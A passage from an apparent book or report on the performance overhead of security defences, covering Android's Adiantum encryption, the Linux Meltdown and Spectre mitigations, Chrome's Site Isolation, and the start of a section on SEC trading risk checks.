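Google had first considered Speck, a fast cipher designed by the US National Security Agency. A draft of *9.9. Data Storage Encryption*, a section of Android's compatibility definition, would have made encryption the default on all new devices with a secure lock screen, with Speck on those where AES ran below 50 MiB per second. Many cryptographers distrusted Speck because of its origin, and Google never adopted the draft.

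In February 2019, Crowley and Biggers announced in *Introducing Adiantum* that manufacturers could use the new encryption method on slow devices launching with Android 9. Three months later, Google said that all devices launching with the next version would have to encrypt user data "with no exceptions" (Brome, 2019, *Android Q Makes Storage Encryption Standard*).

| Android version | Default encryption on new phones |
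|---|---|
| 5.0 (2014) | Recommended |
| 6.0 (2015) | Required if AES runs faster than 50 MiB per second |
| 8.0 (2017) | Same threshold |
| 9 (2018) | Same threshold, measured with the fastest AES method on the device |
| 10 (2019) | Required at any speed |

Google added wording to its rules for Android 9 that closed a possible loophole, so a manufacturer could no longer claim the exemption by measuring a slow software implementation of AES on a phone that had AES instructions.

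From Android 10, Google let manufacturers use Adiantum only on devices without AES instructions. Devices that have them must use AES, which is faster on that hardware. A phone's speed now affects which cipher it uses, but not whether it encrypts. Google's 2026 rules for Android 17 keep this arrangement.

The universal rule did not apply to phones already in use. A phone that launched with an earlier version of Android only has to meet that version's encryption rules, even after an update to Android 10. Someone who bought an exempt phone in 2018 could therefore go without default encryption for as long as they kept it.

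### Who went without encryption

The exempt devices included entry-level phones sold mainly in developing countries, along with some watches and televisions. Expensive phones were encrypted by default, while buyers of cheap ones had to find the setting and accept a slower phone, if the phone supported encryption at all. *Smartphone Encryption*, by ElcomSoft, a company that sells tools for extracting data from phones, estimated that only about 10% of Android phones were encrypted some time after Google's retreat. Many of the unencrypted phones were probably older models, so the exemption can't explain all of them.

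Google defended the exemption by saying that encryption would have made these devices too slow. Eugene Liderman, who worked on Android security strategy, said it would slow some devices "to the point of being unusable", according to TechRadar's *Google is making budget handsets more secure*. Crowley and Biggers described the likely effect more mildly, saying that apps would take much longer to launch and the whole device would feel slower. Manufacturers also had a commercial reason to want the exemption, since shoppers can tell when a phone is slow but not whether it encrypts its storage.

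The defence is plausible for AES on a Cortex-A7. Before its update to Android 5.0, the Nexus 5 could read about 76 megabytes per second from storage. If a phone with similar storage could decrypt only 20 megabytes per second, it would lose at least 73% of its reading speed. With Adiantum, one core could decrypt 112 megabytes per second, faster than the storage could supply data, although decryption would still use processor time and battery. A phone that barely passed the 50 MiB threshold could lose 31% of its reading speed. Cheap phones often have slower storage, which would make all these losses smaller. So Google was willing to impose an overhead well above the supposed 10% limit, but not one that made phones several times slower.

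Overhead was more clearly the deciding factor here than in the histories of PIE and HTTPS. Google wrote a performance exemption into its encryption requirement, and removed it in the first Android version released after Adiantum. The exemption lasted that long partly because nobody had done the design work sooner. ChaCha, Poly1305 and NH, which Adiantum uses, all existed by 2008, as did an earlier design with a similar structure that used AES throughout. Cheap phones could probably have had fast encryption in 2015 without new hardware, but the Android 6.0 rules would not have allowed it because they required all disk encryption to use AES.

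## Linux defences against Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in widely used processors that could leak data, became public in January 2018. Replacing the hardware would take years, so operating systems had to block the leaks in software, which slowed programs down. Linux developers turned on page-table isolation by default, at a typical overhead of about 5%. Later that year they also turned on a defence called STIBP for all programs, but reversed that default within weeks.

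### How working ahead leaks data

A modern processor starts an instruction before earlier ones have finished if its inputs are ready. At a branch, where a program can continue in more than one place, the processor guesses the destination and carries on from there. If the guess was wrong, or an instruction it started early turns out to be forbidden, it discards the results so that they don't affect the program's behaviour.

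But data that the processor fetched for the discarded instructions stays in its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Reading from the cache is faster than reading from main memory, so a program that times its own reads can sometimes work out what data those instructions handled.

Meltdown lets a hostile program read the kernel's memory. Before 2018, operating systems usually mapped that memory in every process's page table, marked off limits to the program. *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations* (Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2019) explains that a vulnerable processor schedules a forbidden read together with the permission check, and the value may reach the cache before the check fails. On Linux, the attack also exposes other programs' data, because the kernel's page table covers all of the machine's memory. Gruss and colleagues list most recent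 Intel, IBM and Apple processors as affected. AMD's processors also check late, but they don't let later instructions use the forbidden data.

Spectre variant 2 exploits indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination the program works out as it runs. The processor predicts the destination from earlier jumps, and a hostile program can influence that history. It can thereby make another program, or the kernel, briefly run the wrong piece of its own code and leave traces in the cache. With hyperthreading, the two threads that share a core can influence each other's predictions. A processor setting called STIBP (Single Thread Indirect Branch Predictors) prevents this.

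### A defence designed for another attack

Gruss, Lipp and colleagues proposed page-table isolation in *KASLR is Dead* in 2017, under the name KAISER, before Meltdown was made public. They wanted to protect the kernel's address randomization, which attackers could defeat by timing how the processor responded to kernel addresses.

KAISER gives each process two page tables. While the program runs, the processor uses a table that leaves out nearly all of the kernel. When the program makes a system call, or a device interrupts it, a small piece of code present in both tables switches to the full table. The kernel switches back when it finishes. This design also blocks Meltdown, because a program can't use the attack to read kernel memory that its page table doesn't contain.

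Hansen (2017), who works at Intel, posted a heavily reworked version of *KAISER* for Linux on 31 October. He described it only as protection for kernel addresses, since Meltdown was still secret. By December, in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation*, Corbet (2017) had noticed that developers were hurrying. A change this deep, with an estimated overhead of 5%, would ordinarily take years of debate, but preparatory parts had already been merged at a stage normally reserved for important fixes. Corbet thought it had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline".

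Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, merged the main part of kernel page-table isolation, the Linux defence against Meltdown, on 29 December 2017. The next day, Galbraith (2017) reported on the kernel mailing list that throughput in a network test had fallen from 3,701 to 3,468 megabytes per second, a loss of 6.3%. The defence stayed on by default. Microsoft and Apple built their own versions, and Windows reduced the overhead somewhat by exempting highly privileged tasks.

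### Why each system call takes longer

Kernel page-table isolation adds two page table switches to every system call. Ren and colleagues found that each switch took around 200 processor cycles on Intel hardware. This raised the total for entering and leaving the kernel from under 100 cycles to at least 400 to 500.

On a processor without process-context identifiers (PCIDs), each page-table switch also empties the TLB, the cache of address translations. PCIDs prevent this by tagging every TLB entry with a number for the page table it came from. The kernel gives a process's two page tables different numbers. After a switch, the processor ignores entries with the wrong number but doesn't delete them, so many are still there when the program resumes. In Ren and colleagues' test of a short file read, isolation added 700 cycles of TLB misses without PCIDs and 30 with them.

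PCIDs don't speed up the page-table changes, and they made one operation slower. When a program removed a medium-sized file from its memory, the slowdown from isolation rose from 18% without PCIDs to 53% with them, because deleting a tagged TLB entry takes longer.

Hansen measured how many times per second a program could make one very quick system call. It managed 5.2 million calls without isolation, 3.0 million with isolation and PCIDs, and 2.2 million with isolation alone. These counts work out to 0.19, 0.33 and 0.45 microseconds per call, so isolation added about 0.14 microseconds with PCIDs and 0.26 without them. T-Systems, a cloud operator, measured the slowdown directly.

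| Test | Extra time per call with PCIDs (microseconds) | Without PCIDs (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One very quick system call (Hansen) | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| System calls on two generations of Linux kernel (T-Systems) | 0.14 to 0.15 | not given |
| Short file read (Ren and colleagues) | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Program that rereads 100 megabytes of data and makes 5,000 calls per second (Gregg) | 1.0 | 4.2 |

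The first three tests gave similar results with PCIDs on. The last has a much higher overhead because the program needs many TLB entries between calls. Gregg measured a slowdown of about 2.1% for this test without PCIDs and 0.5% with them. Larger memory pages, which need fewer TLB entries, turned the slowdown into a 3% speedup. This doesn't mean isolation has no overhead, because larger pages would also have sped up an unprotected system.

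### Estimates from 0.28% to 30%

Gruss, Lipp and colleagues reported an average overhead of 0.28% for KAISER, with a maximum of 0.68%. Hansen disagreed and asked readers to rely on his own figures. Most of his workloads lost less than 10% of their performance, and he gave 5% as a round figure for the typical loss. The largest loss was roughly 30%, in a network test that ran inside one machine and made very many system calls and process switches.

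The 0.28% overhead came from three groups of benchmarks run on a desktop computer with a recent Intel processor. PARSEC (0.37%) and SPLASH-2x (0.09%) consist mainly of parallel computations, which rarely enter the kernel. The third, a PostgreSQL database test, had an overhead of 0.39%. This is surprisingly low for a database, but the test took about 3 minutes 22 seconds whether it ran on one, two or four cores, so it may have been waiting for something other than the processor. The original paper predicted higher overhead on older machines. In May 2017 Gruss (2017) confirmed on a mailing list that the figure applied "only for very recent platforms" and said the team had been surprised to find it so low.

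The Register's *Meltdown's Linux patches alone add big load to CPUs* (2018) quotes Gregg's summary of his tests, which put the overhead at about 2% for 50,000 system calls per second per processor. This works out to an extra 0.4 microseconds per call (0.02 ÷ 50,000 seconds). At that rate, a program would lose 0.28% of its time with 7,000 calls per second, 5% with 125,000 and 30% with 750,000, so all three estimates can be right for different programs. Many of Netflix's services made fewer than 10,000 calls per second, and Gregg expected those to lose less than 0.5%.

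The calculation is approximate because interrupts and switches between processes also count as crossings. The overhead also depends on memory use. Gregg warned that a program with more than 10 megabytes of frequently used data could lose 7% of its performance, although system calls alone would account for only 1%. Some memory access patterns could raise the loss to 17%.

Gruss, Hansen and Gregg concluded in their joint article that the overhead was acceptable with PCIDs and, where possible, large pages. This condition mattered in early 2018 because many machines weren't using PCIDs. Intel's processors had supported them since 2010, but Linux began using them only in version 4.14, released shortly before Meltdown became public. *PCID is now a critical performance/security feature on x86* (Tene, 2018) also found that many cloud customers couldn't use them because the provider's virtual machine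 monitor often hid the feature from guests, including about half of the Amazon virtual machines in Tene's informal survey.

Tene read the code of several Meltdown fixes and found that some, including Red Hat's, appeared to turn page-table isolation off on machines without PCIDs. Owners of those machines could install the update and remain exposed to Meltdown. Isolation was slowest on these machines, and at least one major vendor seems to have considered the overhead worse than the exposure.

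### STIBP's few weeks as a default

Jiri Kosina, a developer at the Linux company SUSE, wrote the patch that turned STIBP on for every program on processors with hyperthreading. Developers merged it in autumn 2018, at the start of work on Linux 4.20, and copied it to the stable versions already in use. Users soon reported slowdowns.

On 18 November, Torvalds (2018) complained in *STIBP by default.. Revert?* that nobody had mentioned how bad the performance loss was, and wrote that some workloads ran 50% slower. He thought it might be better to turn off hyperthreading, as security-conscious users already did. He wanted Linux to warn users once, keep the fast setting, and let "crazy people" who would rather "take a 50% performance hit than worry about a theoretical issue" opt in to the protection. In a second message, he added that enabling STIBP by default gave nothing to the people who cared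 most about security and penalized those who didn't want it.

Kosina (2018) disputed the size of the performance loss and the claim that the threat was theoretical. His own benchmarks gave noisy, inconclusive results, and he recalled a press report of losses between 3% and 20%. Torvalds had not said which workloads lost 50%. Kosina saw a practical danger that code in one browser tab might read another tab's private data, which browser makers were addressing by running websites in separate processes. He had seen demonstrations of such attacks, but not between two threads on one core, which is the case STIBP covers. He also said that Intel had given Linux developers no patch or guidance on this problem for about a year.

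The overhead was high because of how the processors implemented STIBP. LWN, a Linux news site, quotes Torvalds as saying that it "just disables indirect branch prediction entirely" rather than separating the two threads' predictions. This could slow every indirect jump in a program's own code, including those in inner loops that never call the kernel. Arjan van de Ven of Intel replied that neither Intel nor AMD recommended STIBP as a general default, according to Linux Adictos' *Torvalds raised the issue of extended protection against Specterv2*.

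In *Revert "x86/speculation"*, Kroah-Hartman removed the patch from the stable versions because of "major slowdowns" and credited Kosina himself with reporting the problem. Kosina had opposed simply removing it from the main version because users' only remaining defence would be to turn off hyperthreading, which might slow some workloads even more. He preferred a set of patches from Tim Chen of Intel that controlled STIBP separately for each program.

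Linux developers adopted that approach. Gleixner (2018), in *x86/speculation*, made STIBP opt-in by default in a change dated 28 November, ten days after Torvalds's complaint. A program that handles secrets or runs untrusted code can ask the kernel for protection, and any process it starts inherits the setting. Phoronix's *Reworked STIBP Code Lands In Linux 4.20 To Fix The Performance* reports that the new default also covered programs sandboxed with seccomp, the kernel's system-call filter, and that performance returned to normal.

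### Why the two defences had different fates

STIBP probably slowed ordinary programs more than page-table isolation did, but the published ranges overlap. A network test lost 30% of its performance under page-table isolation, while some workloads lost only 3% under STIBP. If overhead alone had decided adoption, the owners of the busiest databases would have had as good a case against page-table isolation as Torvalds had against STIBP.

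Meltdown was a more convincing threat than the attack that STIBP prevents. Meltdown let an ordinary program read kernel memory, and Corbet (2018) reports in *A page-table isolation update* that four groups had found it independently. The other attack required hyperthreading, a hostile program on the same core and suitable code in the victim. Kosina accepted that the need for suitable code made attacks on servers much less practical.

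Whether an alternative was available probably mattered most, because the two defences protect in different ways. STIBP can protect only the programs that enable it, so a bank's server can use it while a video encoder on the same machine runs at full speed. Page-table isolation has to cover the attacker's program, because Meltdown works through the attacker's own page table, and an attacker would never opt in. Linux could at most let trusted programs opt out, and developers circulated patches for this in January 2018. Hansen saw a problem with them, because the programs that most need isolation are often the ones whose owners most want speed. Older processors also had no other fix, since Intel was not planning a microcode update (a change to the processor's built-in software) that would stop Meltdown on them.

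Part of the difference lay in how the patches were prepared and reviewed. Senior developers had spent months on page-table isolation, published measurements and included a switch to turn it off at start-up. Linux also turns it off automatically on processors that are not vulnerable to Meltdown. Molnar (2018), another kernel maintainer, called the STIBP default "an oversight" that had missed the usual performance review. He wrote that anyone who enabled such a defence from then on would have to include measurements. If the STIBP patch had come with measurements, it might have been opt-in from the start.

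### How overhead accumulates

Each of these decisions concerned one defence, but a server has to run all of them together. Ren and colleagues measured common kernel operations on Linux versions released over seven years, from 3.0 to 4.20, using the same Intel server. Three-quarters of the operations had become slower, many by more than half. Between versions 4.13 and 4.15, when Linux added the Meltdown and Spectre defences, overall performance on their tests fell by 55%.

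They traced the large changes to 11 causes, of which four were security measures:

| Security measure | Effect on kernel operations |
|---|---|
| Page-table isolation, against Meltdown | 22% slower on average, up to 63% |
| Retpoline, against Spectre's second variant | Half of the tests more than 10% slower, up to 89% |
| Randomizing where the kernel stores its objects | 37% to 45% slower when using a lot of memory |
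| Extra checks on data copied to and from programs | Up to 18% slower |

These figures apply only to time spent in the kernel. The Spark data-processing system spent 3% of its time there, the PostgreSQL database 17% and the Redis data store 41%. If each used an average mix of kernel operations, a 22% slowdown in the kernel would slow Spark by 0.7% overall, PostgreSQL by 3.7% and Redis by 9%. These estimates fit Hansen's typical figure of 5% fairly well.

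Much of retpoline's overhead was avoidable. Retpoline replaces each indirect jump in the kernel with instructions that trap the processor's speculative execution in a harmless loop, which adds 30 to 35 cycles. In tests by Ren and colleagues, the common system call *select* made 31 such jumps and became 68% slower. Nearly all the jumps came from three places in the code, so they changed it to check for the most likely destinations first and jump to them directly, which is safe from this attack. This reduced the slowdown to 5.7% with the same level of security. An earlier defence, IBRS, was much slower than retpoline. T-Systems found that it added over 600 nanoseconds to each system call in the January 2018 kernels from Red Hat and SUSE, about four times as much as page-table isolation.

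Some of the worst slowdowns were unrelated to security. A configuration mistake made the kernel keep unnecessary records each time a program entered or left it, which slowed the tests by an average of 50%, more than twice the effect of page-table isolation. The mistake remained in five versions of Linux for over 11 months. When Ren and colleagues disabled all 11 changes they had linked to slowdowns, Redis became up to 56% faster, and the web servers Apache and Nginx 33% and 34%. The Morning Paper's *An analysis of performance evolution of Linux's core operations* (2019) notes that four of the 11 explained 88% of these applications' slowdowns. The four were the Meltdown and Spectre defences and two configuration problems. Server slowdowns that people blamed on security in those years could easily have come from configuration instead.

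### Choosing defences by type of attacker

Researchers kept finding related processor flaws, and Linux gained a separate setting for each. By 2025 an administrator who wanted to turn off unnecessary defences had to understand a long list of them. Linux 6.17 added a simpler method. In the *History log* of the method's documentation, Petkov (2025) called it "a lot friendlier" than selecting defences one by one.

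Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* groups defences against 18 vulnerabilities by who might attack whom:

- a program attacking the kernel
- a program attacking another program
- a virtual machine attacking its host
- a virtual machine attacking another virtual machine
- a program or virtual machine attacking whatever runs on the other thread of the same core

Administrators can turn off any group that doesn't apply "in order to recoup system performance". For example, a laboratory that runs only its own software on a computing cluster could turn off the first two. Developers assign defences against newly found flaws to the existing groups, so the administrator's earlier choice applies to them too.

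Turning off the first group weakens the second, because a program that can read the kernel's memory can read other programs' data there. The documentation also says that, in general, nobody has shown these flaws to be exploitable from a browser's sandbox, and suggests that people with single-user systems consider turning off the first group. Kosina took the threat of browser attacks more seriously in 2018 than the documentation does.

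*Define attack vectors* (Kaplan, 2025) kept the existing defaults almost unchanged. All five groups of defences are on unless an administrator says otherwise, except that Linux leaves out the defences against virtual machines when its own virtual machine support is absent. The default does not fully protect against attacks between threads. Full protection against some of these attacks requires turning off hyperthreading, which leaves fewer threads to run programs on, and Linux does that only if the administrator asks.

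## Separate processes for separate websites in browsers

Spectre can let a program read memory that should be off limits, which made it a serious problem for browsers because they routinely run code from unfamiliar websites. Google responded by making Site Isolation, which gives each website its own process, the default in desktop Chrome in 2018. This increased the browser's memory use by about 10%. On Android phones, which have less memory, Chrome still isolates only some sites.

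### From one process to several

In the late 1990s, a browser ran as a single process. One bad page could crash the whole browser, and an attacker who exploited a memory bug gained whatever access the browser had. The same-origin policy stopped one website from reading another's data, but only the browser's own code enforced it.

Google launched Chrome in 2008 as a browser split into several processes. A privileged browser process controls the disk, the network and the windows, and renderer processes draw the pages and run their JavaScript. Each renderer runs in a sandbox that denies it direct access to files and devices, so an attacker who takes one over still has to escape the sandbox to install malware.

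This design protected the computer from websites, but it did much less to protect websites from each other. Different sites often shared a renderer process, according to the *Site Isolation Design Document* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. A frame (a page embedded in another page) usually shared its parent's process even if it came from a different site. Clicking a link generally kept the tab in the same process too. Chrome did both for compatibility, because pages can send messages to each other and older code relied on them being in the same process. It also reused processes to save memory once it had created too many.

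Researchers had already built browsers with stricter separation. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes several and explains why none could handle the whole web. Tahoma (2006) needed each web application to supply a file describing itself. OP, Gazelle and IBOS separated pages by origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port. But a page at mail.example.com and one at login.example.com could both declare themselves part of example.com and then read each other's contents. Up to 13.4% of page loads used this feature, which doesn't work if the two pages are in different processes. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov were Google engineers presenting their own design, so they had reason to stress the faults of earlier ones, but a browser maker could hardly have shipped a change that might break so many pages.

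Firefox took much longer than Chrome to adopt even the basic split. Mozilla began its multi-process project, Electrolysis, in 2009, later put it on hold, and started enabling it for ordinary users in 2016. Many Firefox add-ons accessed web pages directly and stopped working when the pages moved to another process. From June 2017 Firefox used up to four processes for web content, a number Mozilla chose partly to limit memory use. Pages from different sites still shared these processes.

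### What Site Isolation adds

Site Isolation limits each renderer process to pages from one site. Chrome defines a site as the protocol plus the registered domain name, such as https://example.com, so mail.example.com and login.example.com can still share a process. This is weaker than separating origins, but it keeps old pages working and needs fewer processes.

Embedded frames were the hardest part. Suppose a news page contains an advertisement from another site. Under Site Isolation, Chrome displays the page as follows:

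1. The browser process works out the site of each frame from its address and assigns it to a renderer process for that site.
2. Each renderer process lays out and draws only its own frames.
3. A separate process combines the results into one picture, so neither site can see what the other has drawn.
4. In place of each frame that belongs to another process, a renderer process keeps a stand-in, called a proxy. If the news page sends the advertisement a message, the proxy passes it to the browser process, which delivers it.

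Any feature that relied on a whole page being in one process had to change. To find a word on a page, for example, the browser process now has to send the search to every renderer process involved and combine the results, without revealing one site's content to another. Printing, spellchecking and screen readers needed similar work.

Separate processes would achieve little if a hostile page could request another site's private data. Websites are allowed to load images and scripts from other sites, so a page could request a bank statement as though it were an image. The image would fail to display, but the statement would already be in the attacker's process. Chrome therefore blocks HTML, XML and JSON responses from other sites, the formats that usually carry private data. Many servers mislabel scripts as HTML, so Chrome also checks the start of each file. Without that check, it would block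 20% of responses instead of under 1%.

Chrome's Site Isolation project took five years. About 350 people added or changed roughly 450,000 lines of code. They released it in stages to limit the damage from any mistake. Chrome 56 separated browser extensions from web pages, Chrome 63 let companies turn on Site Isolation for themselves, and Chrome 67 made it the default on desktop computers. Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018) reported that 99% of desktop users had it by July 2018. Google left it off for the other 1% to keep comparing performance.

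### The field experiment

For two weeks from 1 October 2018, Reis and colleagues measured the overhead of Site Isolation by comparing equal-sized groups of Chrome 69 users on Windows, with and without it. The results below are given as percentiles. Half of the measurements were higher than the 50th percentile, and 1% were higher than the 99th. The percentage changes come from unrounded data.

| Measurement | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation | Change |
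|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, 50th percentile | 4.4 | 6.2 | +43.5% |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 | +50.6% |
| Memory per renderer process, 50th percentile | 87.2 MB | 42.3 MB | −51.5% |
| Total browser memory, 25th percentile | 353 MB | 398 MB | +12.6% |
| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | +8.6% |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms | +2.25% |
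| Time until a page first shows content, 99th percentile | 14.6 s | 14.8 s | +1.58% |
| Same, after pressing back or forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms | +28.3% |
| Same, after pressing back or forward, 99th percentile | 4,637 ms | 4,952 ms | +6.8% |

Total memory rose far less than the number of processes because Site Isolation mostly splits existing work among more processes. Each process still needs some memory of its own, which accounts for the 9% to 13% increase. At the 50th percentile, the browser used 75 MB more. People with very many pages open had the smallest percentage increase but the largest absolute one, about 500 MB.

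Some work moved between processes. At the 99th percentile, average processor use rose by 8.2% in the browser process, which had more messages to pass on, but fell by a third in each renderer process. The response to typing hardly changed. Scrolling by touch responded 2.6% more slowly at the 50th percentile and 10.7% more slowly at the 99th, because the browser process sometimes had to query a page's process to find out which frame the user was touching.

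The experiment is unusually good evidence because it covers the mix of tabs and sites that people use. The
researchers also published unfavorable results, including the slower back button, even though they wanted their project to succeed.

### How Chrome hid the overhead

Site Isolation raised from 5.73% to 56.0% the share of navigations that moved a tab to a different process. Starting a process takes far longer than a system call, but a person opens a new page at most once every few seconds and usually has to wait for the network anyway.

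Chrome starts the new process while it waits for the website to respond, which keeps much of the startup time from adding to the user's wait. It also keeps a spare renderer process ready for the next site the user opens, and starts another in the background when the spare is used. Without the spare, the time until a page first showed content would have risen by 5.1% at the 25th percentile instead of 2.25%.

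The back button gained less from this because Chrome often has a copy of the previous page, so there is no wait for the network during which to start a process. The spare process still reduced the slowdown from 40.7% to 28.3%, or from about 72 milliseconds to 50.

To save memory, Chrome puts pages from the same site in one process when it can. If one tab already shows a page from example.com, a frame from example.com in another tab joins its process. Frames usually need few resources, so Chrome always looks for a process they can share. Whole tabs can be much heavier, and putting several in one process can slow them all down. Chrome therefore combines tabs only when the number of processes passes a limit based on the computer's memory. Reis and colleagues estimated that the 99th percentile of process counts would have been 79.7 without sharing, compared with the 52.7 they measured. However,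 a frame that crashes or freezes can affect others from the same site that share its process.

### Why single-page tests gave different results

Reis and colleagues also loaded 11 popular websites one at a time in a fresh copy of Chrome. The memory overhead was highest, at 89%, for a gaming site that needed ten processes. Amazon and a travel site each needed five processes, but memory use rose by only 5% for Amazon, compared with 31% for the travel site, because Amazon's page was much larger to begin with. Google's home page needed no extra process but still used 4% more memory because Chrome kept a spare process.

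When only one tab is open, its frames can't share processes with other tabs. The typical user in the field experiment had four tabs, and pages with as many embedded sites as the gaming site probably made up a small part of most people's browsing. A developer who had relied on the single-page results might have decided that Site Isolation used too much memory to ship.

The same tests overstated Site Isolation's speed. Most pages appeared sooner with it because the researchers replayed recorded network traffic, which reduced the network delay. Process start-up then made up more of the total time, so having a spare process ready saved a larger share of it.

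### Why Google accepted the extra memory

Google had been working on Site Isolation for years before it learned of Spectre, originally to contain attackers who had found a bug in the renderer. Spectre made the project more urgent because researchers showed that ordinary JavaScript could use it to read data elsewhere in its own process, including data from other sites, without a browser bug.

Browser makers first tried to block the attack within the process, partly by making clocks less precise, since the attack depends on measuring very short times. Chrome also disabled SharedArrayBuffer, a way for parts of a program to share memory, because attackers could build a precise clock from it. Disabling it disrupted legitimate web applications such as AutoCAD. Restricting clocks was also a weak defence, because attackers had other ways to measure time and could repeat an operation until the difference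 was large enough for a coarse clock to detect.

The other method was to change the machine code that the browser generates from JavaScript. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), by the developers of Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, describes several such defences and their effect on Octane, a standard benchmark. The defence with the least overhead, which slowed Octane by 10%, protected lists of data. The code normally checks that a requested position is within the list, but the processor may predict that the check will pass and read outside the list before the check finishes. V8 added a calculation that changes any position outside the list to zero, so a wrong prediction leads to a harmless read.

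A broader version that also covered other kinds of checks slowed Octane by 19%. Retpoline, the defence that Linux developers used in the kernel, made Octane take about 1.5 times as long, because JavaScript uses so many indirect jumps. Stopping the processor from working ahead at every branch made it take 2.8 times as long.

None of these was a complete defence. In one variant of Spectre, the processor reads a memory location before an earlier write to it has finished, and so uses old data. V8's developers found no practical way to prevent this in software. The defences were also fragile. An engineer once accidentally removed some of them while making an unrelated improvement to the compiler.

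Site Isolation let Google remove most of these restrictions. Chrome turned off the compiler defences on desktop from version 70 and brought back SharedArrayBuffer. According to V8's *Untrusted code mitigations*, the defences had slowed heavy computation by as much as 15%. A protection that replaces a slower one adds less net overhead than its own overhead suggests. The field experiment probably didn't capture this gain because it used Chrome 69, the last version with the old defences on.

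The speedup was not large for everyone, though. The V8 team found that the same defences had a negligible effect on Speedometer, a benchmark that resembles ordinary web applications. For someone who mostly read news and email, Site Isolation used more memory with little noticeable gain in speed. It probably mattered more to Google that there was no adequate alternative. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* quotes an engineer as saying that the V8 team increasingly saw "no viable alternative to Site Isolation". The compiler defences had been meant as a stopgap until Site Isolation was ready.

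Site Isolation was borderline under the 10% rule, and its memory overhead was about twice the 5% in Microsoft's contest criteria. But many desktop computers have memory to spare, and users are less likely to notice an extra 75 MB than a slower page. Overhead was one reason the design separated sites instead of origins and let pages share processes. The five-year wait came mainly from the work of rebuilding the browser without breaking websites, rather than from overhead.

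Site Isolation was also useful against attacks other than Spectre. Between 2014 and 2018, Chrome's developers received 94 reports of bugs that let one site read another's pages. They received nine in the six months before Site Isolation became the default and two in the six months after. Site Isolation would have blocked both of the later bugs. These numbers are small, and researchers may have turned to other kinds of bugs. In Chrome 77, Google extended Site Isolation on desktop to protect other sites' data even from an attacker who has taken full control of a renderer process.

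### A smaller version for Android

Google decided that the same protection would use too much memory on phones. Isolating every site would have raised memory use by more than 10% on many Android devices, which Chromium's developers wrote "can be prohibitive". In their conference slides *Site Isolation*, Oskov and Reis called Android a harder workload because only a single tab is active. Android also closes background processes to free memory, leaving fewer for new frames to share. The single-page tests that were misleading for desktop computers are therefore more representative of phones.

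In September 2019, Chrome 77 began isolating sites where the user had entered a password, on Android devices with at least 2 gigabytes of memory. Chromium's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) reports a memory overhead of 3% to 5%. Chrome stores a record of which sites to isolate until the user clears the browsing history, and it started with a list of sites where many people enter passwords. All other sites can still share a process, but that process can't obtain data belonging to the isolated sites.

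This approach uses memory where a leak would probably do the most harm, but it depends on Chrome recognizing sensitive sites. Some people never type a password on a site because they log in through another company, such as Google. In July 2021, Chrome 92 began isolating sites that use this kind of login, along with sites that request isolation with a particular security header. Google said its data showed that this change had no noticeable effect on overall memory use or performance, but that isolating all sites was still "too costly for most Android devices".

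At the same time, Google turned off V8's compiler defences on Android. This made the browser faster, and the most important sites had a better defence in Site Isolation. But sites in shared processes lost a partial protection that nothing replaced. Google mentioned no exception for phones with less than 2 gigabytes of memory, which had no Site Isolation.

Chrome now also isolates Android sites where the user submits a form. People at higher risk, such as journalists and politicians, can turn on a setting called Advanced Protection. Google's *Advancing Protection in Chrome on Android* explains that this isolates every site if the device has at least 4 gigabytes of memory. The coverage in 2026 depends heavily on the device, according to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* and Google's description of Advanced Protection:

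| Where Chrome runs | Websites with their own process |
|---|---|
| Windows, Mac, Linux and ChromeOS | All |
| Android, at least 4 GB of memory, with Advanced Protection | All |
| Android, at least 2 GB of memory | Mainly sites where the user logs in or submits a form |
| Android, less than 2 GB of memory | None |
| Web pages shown inside other Android apps (WebView) | None |
| iPhone and iPad | None |

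Owners of the cheapest phones get the least protection, as they did with disk encryption before Adiantum. Nobody has yet found a way to give every site its own process without using more memory. Chromium's developers have switched off the memory threshold in the version of Android that runs on desktop computers, so isolation is always active there.

### Firefox and Safari

Mozilla's version of Site Isolation, Project Fission, reached desktop Firefox in late 2021, more than three years after Chrome's. By then Google had shown that a browser could isolate every site without breaking existing websites or using an unreasonable amount of memory. Mozilla still had to rebuild Firefox to support frames in separate processes, so the delay is better evidence of the engineering effort required than of the performance overhead.

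Firefox for Android added Site Isolation later still, in version 147 on 13 January 2026, according to Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2026). Like Chrome, it protected only sites it considered high-value. An answer on Mozilla's support forum says that Mozilla turned the feature off again in version 147.0.2 because it still had bugs.

Safari has used several processes for years, but according to Chromium's documentation, its engine, WebKit, does not support Site Isolation or frames in separate processes. Chrome on iPhones has the same limitation because Apple has generally required other companies' browsers there to use WebKit. Recent iPhones have far more memory than the 2 gigabytes Chrome requires for Site Isolation on Android, so a shortage of memory can't fully explain why iPhone browsers don't isolate any sites.

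## Risk checks on automated stock trading

Until 2011, some American brokers let fast trading firms send orders to stock exchanges unchecked. A check delayed an order by a fraction of a millisecond, which could be long enough for a competitor to get the trade first. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, which required every broker with direct access to an exchange to make these checks.

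Risk checks limit the orders a trading program can send but don't separate it from other programs, so they aren't a form of isolation. They are still relevant because their delay harmed the trading firm, while its broker and other investors could bear much of the loss from a bad order.

### How orders bypassed the broker

Only brokers can be members of a US exchange, and each is legally responsible for everything sent under the identifier that marks its orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the proposal for the rule, describes two ways in which brokers lent their identifiers to customers. A customer's orders passed through the broker's systems under direct market access, but went straight to the exchange under sponsored access. Traders called sponsored access "unfiltered" or "naked" when nobody checked the orders first. Some brokers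 took the customer's word that it had its own checks.

SEC chair Schapiro said in *Statement at SEC Open Meeting* (2010) that customers wanted unfiltered access mostly for "a fraction of a second advantage". She compared giving them this access to lending a car to a friend who has no licence.

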